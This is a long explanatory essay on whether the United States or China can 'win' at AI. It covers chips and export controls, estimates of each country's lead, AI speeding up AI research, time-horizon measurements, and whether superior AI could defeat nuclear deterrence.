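# Can a Country Win at AI, and Who Should Control It?

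## Who is competing over AI, and where do they stand?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising what is in a picture. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems. Since about 2024, American officials have described the competition between the two countries as a race and promised to win it, though they seldom say what winning would mean. The Chinese government has published different goals, mostly about using AI across the economy.

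### Basic terms and the supply chain

Today's AI systems run on models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights until the output is useful. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems that qualify change every few months. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Most leading American models are closed, which means customers pay to use them over the internet but don't get the weights.

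Two more terms describe what may come next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. But on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for all AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). A US regulation on "SI chips" therefore concerns ordinary AI chips. Outside government, the word still typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal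 agencies*.

AI depends on a long supply chain, and a country can be strong in one part of it and weak in another. Developers need compute to train and run AI, meaning computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture chips designed by American companies, above all Nvidia. Data centres hold hundreds of thousands of these chips, and the largest now draw a gigawatt or more, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. Developers train models there, and other businesses build applications on those models, from coding assistants to factory robots.

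### The companies and the two governments

The main American model developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, own the largest data centres, so they are called hyperscalers. The Chinese developers include Alibaba (Qwen) and three younger companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM). Huawei and Cambricon design Chinese AI chips, and SMIC is the best-known Chinese company that manufactures them.

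In the United States, the White House sets AI policy, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips companies may export. China's cabinet, the State Council, issues national plans that ministries and local governments fund. Companies build most of the AI in both countries, though how far either government can command them is a separate question.

### How the competition became a race

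In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, so the comparison implies that AGI is a single thing one country obtains before the others. Many people who talk about the race do not share this strong assumption.

The idea of an AI race gained force on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, first released four months earlier, and cost far less to use. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. R1 made China a visible competitor, where before it had been easy to assume that restrictions on chip sales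 were keeping the country well behind.

Trump's administration made the race official policy in July 2025. At the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), headed "Winning the Race", Trump called it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, compare the contest to the space race and say the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. These advantages may not all go to the same country. The plan groups its policies under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

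Later statements repeated the aim but added little about what it meant. In June 2026, a cybersecurity order restated the goal of "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether it should. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

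China's declared aims read differently. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, described the goal of Chinese policymakers as using AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services, with AGI not the target. The main current policy is "AI Plus", which the State Council set out in August 2025. It calls for the penetration of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. (Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, a column of October 2025, gives these as shares of key sectors and places them in China's 14th Five-Year Plan, but the numbers are those of AI Plus.)

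China is nonetheless competing for the lead. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and China's armed forces have long sought military uses for AI. Chan attributes China's emphasis on deployment partly to shortages of compute and capital, so its priorities might change if those shortages eased. Still, Rendall and colleagues, writing in autumn 2026, judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

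### Where the two countries stand at the end of 2026

American companies have the best models, but estimates of their lead depend on who measures it and in what unit. Recent estimates come from a Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*; from Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026); and from the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

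| Estimate | Date | What it compares | US lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser, quoted by Froman | October 2025 | the two countries' AI in general | 3 to 6 months |
| Chan | April 2026 | top models across industry benchmarks | "several months or more" |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | model performance | 6% (9% in May; an average of 10–15% over the previous year) |
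| Mozilla | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models against the US frontier | 4 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | performance of top models | about 3% |

The percentages and the months measure different things. A percentage is a difference in performance, usually on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. As models approach the top mark on a test, the difference between them shrinks even if one country still reaches each level with the same delay, so a fall from 6% to 3% does not mean that the lag has halved. Months are closer to what people mean by a capability lead, but they depend on which tests the estimator picks. Froman noted that in 2025 the US standards agency NIST found the best American model 20% ahead of DeepSeek's on software engineering. By June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model programs on its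 own. These comparisons also leave out any model that a company keeps for its own use. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate of the lead, from four months to perhaps somewhat more than half a year.

The American advantage is much larger in compute. Chan put the four hyperscalers' combined investment plans for 2026 at $650 billion. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese spenders, plans to invest a little over $53 billion across three years, so the average hyperscaler's yearly budget is about nine times Alibaba's, though a dollar does not buy the same computing power in both countries. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. Market share does not measure quality, and Huawei's individual chips remain well behind Nvidia's. Huawei compensates by wiring many weaker chips into one system, which uses more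 electricity. It expects to make 750,000 of its newest chips this year. Manufacturing is the tighter limit. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print each fine layer in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

The model gap is small despite the wide compute gap partly because Chinese developers use engineering techniques that save compute. They rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters on any given piece of text, and on quantisation, which stores the parameters as less precise numbers. Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, also helps narrow the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all documented large distillation campaigns against their models. Chan considers these campaigns serious but insufficient to explain the results, since Chinese laboratories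 also publish real innovations that American researchers recognise.

There is no standard measure of AI adoption, and China and the United States lead on different ones. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and developers have built more derivative models on them. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But downloads don't measure use, since they are free and one download may serve a million people or nobody. American companies earn far more revenue from the use of their models. According to Froman, China's industry ministry estimated that over 60% of the country's large manufacturers would have adopted some form of AI by the end of 2025, though "some form" could range from extensive use to a single camera on an assembly line.

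China's clearest advantage is in energy and manufacturing. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. Solar panels and wind turbines reach full capacity only part of the time. If the new plants average a fifth of their maximum output, a rough but reasonable figure, they would supply about 108 gigawatts on average. That is about twice what the International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use in 2030, which is 426 terawatt-hours over the year, or an average of 49 gigawatts. American developers already warn of a power bottleneck. China also installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. Most such robots do fixed, repetitive work without advanced AI, so the count is better evidence of where AI-driven machines could spread quickly than of where they already have.

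### What American export controls restrict

The compute gap is partly the result of deliberate US policy. During Trump's first term, the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories and kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. In October 2022, and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chips worldwide and controlled some model weights, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

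These controls covered chip shipments, but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in another country. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that sells Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia.

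A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the renting of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a seller anywhere in the world now needs a US licence to supply covered chips if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, far fewer than a frontier data centre uses. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also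 adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Its stated purpose, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips to train advanced models.

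It is too early to know whether the new rule works, and the older ones have a mixed record. Chan argues that the older rules slowed Chinese developers in the near term but may speed China up later, because they made self-sufficiency in chips a national project. The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show whether the controls work, since nobody knows how large it would be without them. For now, China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain, according to research Stewart reports.

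Beijing can restrict exports too. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for products anywhere in the world containing as little as 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths, which are used in high-tech magnets and machinery. It suspended the rules a month later under a trade truce, which the two governments have since extended to 10 January 2027. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect, but the dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

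## Does the competition have a finish line?

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" leaves open what a country would have to do to win. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, has written in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" to prevail over China. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, American strategy rests on the belief that the two countries are in a decisive race to AGI and that whoever reaches it first gets a permanent strategic advantage. This claim is much stronger than saying that American companies are ahead, and it is the one that would justify large sacrifices for speed.

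### What winning would require

For a country to win at AI in this strong sense, four things have to be true:

1. There is a measure, so that people can tell who is ahead.
2. The contest ends, or the lead lasts. Otherwise "winning" only means being in front on the day someone looks.
3. The loser can't recover, either by catching up or by doing better at something else that matters as much.
4. The beneficiary is the country. A government, its AI companies, their shareholders and its citizens are different groups, and a gain for one can be a loss for another.

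People also use "win" more loosely, for a victory that may not last, as when a football club wins the league one year and finishes fifth the next. A title that is contested every year isn't worth extraordinary risks, so this sense of "win" supports only modest policies.

The Moon landing, which the White House's AI plan invokes, meets the conditions fairly well. Anyone with a television could check whether a person had reached the Moon, Apollo 11 got there in July 1969, and nobody can be first again. But the Moon was the finish line only because President Kennedy chose it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. The Soviet Union would have won a race to a nearer goal. The race could end with the landing partly because the Soviet Union lost little except prestige and remained a superpower for two more decades. According to Axios' *AI's global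 race in the dark*, both countries then retreated from human exploration of space for decades.

The stakes were far higher with the atomic bomb, which also had a clear threshold. The United States tested one in July 1945. For four years it alone had the most powerful weapon ever built, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from testing its own in August 1949. Decades of expensive stalemate followed, in which American citizens lived within range of Soviet missiles. The current American lead in AI models is around four to six months, roughly a tenth as long as the nuclear monopoly, though each month may count for more because AI changes faster.

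The industrial revolution is the most like AI of the three, because it changed nearly every kind of work, and it had no finish line. Britain industrialised first, but by 1900 the United States and Germany both made more steel. Industrialising later had done them little harm. China, which had barely begun to industrialise, lost two wars to Britain in the mid-1800s. Britain's lead therefore gave it a large advantage over countries that stayed far behind but a much smaller one over those that followed closely, as China does in AI today. The benefits were also uneven within Britain, where by most estimates workers' wages rose much more slowly than output for several decades.

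### Furman's fast car

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, says in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026) that AI has no finish line and therefore "there's no such thing as winning the race". He compares frontier AI to a car whose top speed rises from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers care about the extra speed, but 100 is enough for everyone else. If AI develops this way, the leading companies are competing for a shrinking group of customers who need the best models, while most people can use much weaker ones.

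Furman made exceptions for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, where having the best model matters, and for national security work such as military espionage, where the second best may not be good enough. He also said that the location of the leading companies helps determine which country's shareholders become rich.

The comparison depends on ordinary work having a speed limit, and some of it seems to. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the best American and Chinese models already differed only marginally at drafting text, summarising documents and writing routine code. But a better model can sometimes do work that a weaker one can't do at all, and the comparison doesn't fit those cases. Furman's exceptions also cover much of what governments worry about. And if AI research needs the best models, a lead in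 that small segment could help with everything else.

### Why a lead is hard to keep

A company or country can keep a lead by locking in its customers. Furman doubts that this will work as well in AI as it did in social networking. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but a ChatGPT user loses nothing when a friend prefers Claude, and switching between the two is still fairly easy. Furman calls the outcome an open question, but expects the United States and China to keep learning from and copying each other.

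Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In 2024 OpenAI kept quiet about how o1 worked, but its release showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek's R1 soon followed. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies ran distillation campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

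These cases are good evidence that ideas about models leak, but weaker evidence that a lead is worthless, since a follower that stays four months behind never catches up. A company can also keep its best model for internal use, so its rivals don't get the hint that a public release would give them.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in EUV lithography and stealth aircraft. Those leads rest on factories, huge investments and unwritten manufacturing know-how, while AI advances spread through papers, paid access to models and hired researchers. But AI also depends on this kind of manufacturing, because it runs on chips that EUV machines print. Kahl estimated that American companies had roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. This hardware lead may well outlast the lead in models. Arbel and Tokson think the strongest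 argument for a lasting lead is that AI could improve itself, so that a small advantage would compound. They doubt this would last, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck.

Unless a lead compounds in this way, Arbel and Tokson argue, a country could win for good only by disabling its competitor. It would have to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. The history of nuclear weapons supports their argument, since the United States did none of these things to the Soviet Union and lost its monopoly. A politician who promises permanent victory should say whether it includes any of these measures, because few voters would assume that a "race" does.

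### Five races instead of one

AI may be several contests, some of which a country could win. Kahl had earlier worked on this idea with Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, their summary of their 2025 Foreign Affairs essay *The Real AI Race*, lists five races between the United States and China. Kahl and Mitre wanted Washington to win four and avoid the fifth, a race to the bottom on safety. The last column of the table applies the four conditions above, which are stricter.

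| Race | The American position, according to Kahl and Mitre | Could a country win it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To reach AGI first | A narrow and fragile lead | Only if people could agree that AGI had arrived, and the lead then lasted |
| To use AI in defence and intelligence | Slow procurement and no early access to new models; China turns commercial technology into military capability more easily | Not for good, though one side could win a particular war or crisis |
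| To spread AI through the economy | Strong in software, behind in manufacturing and robots | No, since both countries can become more productive at once |
| To supply the world's AI infrastructure | Focused on wealthy partners, while China offers poorer countries subsidised, "good enough" systems | Yes, as a market share, though customers can leave |
| To the bottom on safety | Both countries face a temptation to cut corners | No, it only has losers |

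The race to AGI looks most like a sprint, but it has no agreed measure. Froman asks in a column for the Council on Foreign Relations how anyone would know that AGI had arrived, and Axios points out that experts don't even share a definition of "smart". The United States and China may not be running the same race, since Chan finds that China is more focused on other races, such as those for model efficiency and adoption. A country that stays out of the race to AGI can still suffer from the result.

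Only the infrastructure race has a winning score. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that the United States wins if 80% of the world uses the American "tech stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and software that AI runs on, and loses if 80% uses China's. Share of use is a real measure, and one country's gain is the other's loss. But the competition continues after a country reaches 80%, and a large share can shrink quickly, as Nvidia's did in China.

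By January 2026 Kahl no longer thought a decisive victory for either country was the most plausible outcome. He expected "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls the contest a "diffusion marathon", where diffusion means the spread of a technology to the people and industries that use it. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) also recommends running a marathon. The useful idea behind the metaphor is that widespread adoption will matter more in the long run than having the best model first, but a marathon still has a finish line, which doesn't fit this competition.

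Winning one of these races does not guarantee that the country as a whole benefits. Shareholders of American AI companies may live anywhere, and Airbnb, an American company, gains from using a Chinese model. Kahl and Mitre warn that AI could cause mass unemployment in the United States, so the country could lead in adoption while many Americans end up worse off. AI companies have reasons to blur the distinction between winning a race and benefiting the country. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the industry has used the China story to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The companies may be right about the rivalry, but their success in persuading Washington is poor evidence that the public gains from it.

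### Is the race only talk?

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, argue that "who is winning?" is the wrong question, because talk of a race helps to create one. As evidence, they compared how four sources discussed DeepSeek in the months after it released R1. The two official sources were US government texts and Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency. The others were the discussion site Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Liu and Widder organised the comparison around sovereignty, scale and openness, and linked these themes to physical things (chips, data centres and files of model weights).

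DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia H800s, lower-specification chips that Nvidia built to sell in China under US export controls. The sources responded to this in four ways. American officials concluded that the controls had gaps and needed tightening. Xinhuanet concluded that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese companies to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software. Reddit users focused on Nvidia's share price.

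The findings on scale are similar. R1 used a small fraction of the compute that people assumed its American rivals needed, which could have weakened the case for ever larger data centres. But neither government abandoned scale, and American officials called for faster construction. Liu and Widder use the term "discursive-material articulation" for a loop in which claims about a race justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and people then cite these as proof that the race exists.

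A comparison of texts is good evidence about how people argue, and this one shows officials drawing opposite lessons from the same hardware. It can't establish Liu and Widder's larger conclusion that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Researchers would need budgets, trade data and records of decisions to find out whether the two countries respond to each other's moves. Someone who worries about Nvidia's share price may still believe there is a race. Reddit and Zhihu users are also not a representative sample of either public, and Zhihu operates under Chinese censorship.

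Even if talk did start the race, the race could still be real. Paraná (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an essay for the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, accepts that the technological rivalry is real and adds that race stories can make themselves true, because both sides speed up if each assumes that the other will exploit any restraint. The magazine has an interest in criticising American rhetoric, but Arbel and Tokson, writing from the United States, describe the same mechanism. Once two governments have built the data centres and imposed the controls, they are competing, whatever first persuaded them to, but that doesn't give the competition a finish line.

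### Decisive moments and three meanings of winning

Even in a race without an end, being ahead at a particular moment can decide something important. Sam Roggeveen makes this point in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, replying to Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology. Wang doubts that the United States could monopolise superintelligence, just as it could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen agrees that coming second or third may not have mattered much during the Cold War, but argues that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first.

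On this view, an AI lead matters most if it coincides with a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, and if the leader can use it before the rival catches up. A lead of a few months leaves little time to do that. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, considers a phase in which only one of the two countries has AGI. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the country that had it would still need to make it do valuable work at a reasonable cost. The report also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if the country in second place can recover.

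The reply therefore supports only the limited claim that a country can win something specific at a particular time. American officials and companies usually have one of three things in mind.

One way a country could win is on capability, meaning that its best AI is better than anyone else's. Its lead can be measured roughly in months, but the victory would last only if that lead became a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let the country dominate the world.

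Another possible finish line is using AI to produce a larger share of the world's output. Estimates of how much larger that share would be depend heavily on the growth model an economist uses. One country's gain in share is a loss for others, but they can still become much richer.

The third meaning of winning is spreading political values. Drexel (2026) argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that a moral contest over privacy, human agency and the relationship between individuals and the state lies beneath the military and economic one. Supporters of the race often present a choice between free American AI and AI under the control of the Chinese Communist Party. This kind of victory is the hardest to measure, and a country could achieve the other two without it if it had the best models and the largest economy but became less free itself.

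## Could the most capable AI give one country lasting dominance?

A lead in AI would end the competition only if it became a decisive strategic advantage, philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough to dominate the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely, and only an advantage that meets this stricter definition would count as winning for good.

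The idea reached a wider policy audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world was at stake in the race with China. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that the essays have reportedly been influential in US policy circles.

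In the argument for lasting dominance, AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research, so the leading country's next models arrive sooner. Those models speed up research further, and a lead of a few months grows into a much larger one. The leader then uses its AI to design better weapons or break into enemy computer systems, which gives it military superiority. Its rivals can't catch up or protect themselves in time. If any of these steps fails, the leader may still have a large advantage, but it doesn't dominate the world.

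### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

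These percentages don't translate directly into faster progress. Suppose agents did 46% of all research work instantly, while people did the other 54% at their old speed. Research would take 54% as long as before, so it would go about 1.85 times as fast. Agents could speed it up further only by taking over more of the work. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results. It could also be larger if agents run useful experiments that people wouldn't have had time for. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for each human working day. But OpenAI cautioned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

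METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

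Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview. The situation may also have changed between the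 two.

AI is therefore very likely speeding up research at some leading companies, but nobody outside them can determine exactly how much. All three companies are American or American-owned, so their figures can't show whether the United States is gaining on China.

### What is a six-month lead worth?

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving, the time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that researchers first record how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks. For each model, they then fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance is 50%.

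This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It now doubles about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and public models reach up to 27 hours on the newest, mostly software-related tasks.

Dividing a lead in months by the doubling time gives the number of doublings, and raising 2 to that number gives the ratio between the leader's and the follower's task lengths. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead gives a ratio of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the leader's best model has a horizon of 27 hours, the follower's best model has one of about 8.5 hours. A four-month lead, which is closer to recent estimates of the American lead over China, gives a ratio of about 2.2. At the old seven-month doubling time, a six-month lead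 would have given a ratio of only 1.8.

The ratio between the two countries' horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that affects both countries' models equally would mostly cancel out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

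The practical meaning of a ratio of 3.2 is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A follower could be far behind the leader in programming but no worse at work like designing evaluations.

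Costs also fall quickly, which helps the follower. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or about 3.6-fold (the square root of 13) over six months. A follower that reaches the leader's current score six months from now will therefore pay about 3.6 times less to run a model at that level than the leader pays now. This doesn't mean that training the model costs 3.6 times less. The leader's costs fall as well, so by then it can run today's model just as cheaply while also having a better one.

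Neither ratio measures military power. A model that can complete programming tasks three times as long isn't three times as good at finding submarines, and an enemy hides and adapts in ways that a programming task doesn't. Low running costs help an army only if it has the drones, sensors and trained people for the software to direct.

### Does a lead grow by itself?

If the doubling time stays constant, a country with a six-month lead stays ahead by a factor of 3.2 year after year, even as both countries improve enormously. That factor grows only if progress keeps accelerating or the leader improves faster than the follower.

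METR's estimate for Anthropic can serve as an illustration. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research, while the follower continues at the old speed. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old speed, and the follower makes one year's worth. Measured at the old speed, the lead grows from six months to 18, and then by another 12 months each year.

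But the follower probably won't stay at the old speed. After six months it will have AI as good as the leader had at the start, and this AI might double its speed too. By then the leader is ahead by 12 months of old-speed progress, twice the original difference in capability. Both now move twice as fast, so the follower can cover that distance in six months, and the lead in calendar time is unchanged.

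The lead, measured in months, grows only if something, such as a shortage of compute, stops the follower from repeating the leader's progress. American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, partly because of export controls, so they can run more AI systems as researchers and more experiments. This advantage is the best reason to think the American lead could grow.

Estimates of the lead changed little between October 2025 and September 2026, although METR's estimate implies that Anthropic sped up a great deal over roughly the same period. But the estimates of the lead leave out unreleased models, and Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, says the acceleration shows up only when one counts those models. The true gap may therefore be wider than the gap between released models.

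AI progress may also stop accelerating. It keeps accelerating only if each generation of AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to evidence of diminishing returns from adding compute and data, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. They accept that better algorithms might avoid this limit, and consider the question open.

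Even a growing lead may not be big enough to give one country dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. Defeating a rival at level 15 may take level 30, although people who expect a decisive advantage often picture a level that lets its owner defeat anyone just one level below. A country with very advanced AI would then dominate one with today's AI, but not one whose AI was nearly as good. This is plausible, but nobody knows how large the gap would need to be, and for cyberattacks it could be small.

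### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so even if the United States led in AI, it could dominate them only if it no longer had to fear nuclear retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, told 80,000 Hours that the stakes of the AI competition depend on whether deterrence survives. If it does, even the leader in AI will face significant limits on what it can impose on a nuclear-armed adversary.

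Rendall and colleagues describe two ways some analysts fear AI could end deterrence. It might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that the leading country could destroy them all at once, or it might make a missile defence that lets nothing through. LawAI, a legal research institute, summarises Aschenbrenner's version, in which superintelligent AI uses sensors to locate nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. LawAI is unsure whether he is right.

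A third possibility is a cyber weapon that overrides an enemy's defences and disables its command systems. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers this and quotes a report that likens the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out that the Spanish had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, that smallpox killed much of the Aztec population, and that the Aztecs had no way to retaliate by destroying Spanish cities.

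James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025) that countermeasures would defeat all three. He writes that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. An AI leader with a huge economy and excellent conventional forces would still risk losing its cities if it invaded a nuclear-armed country.

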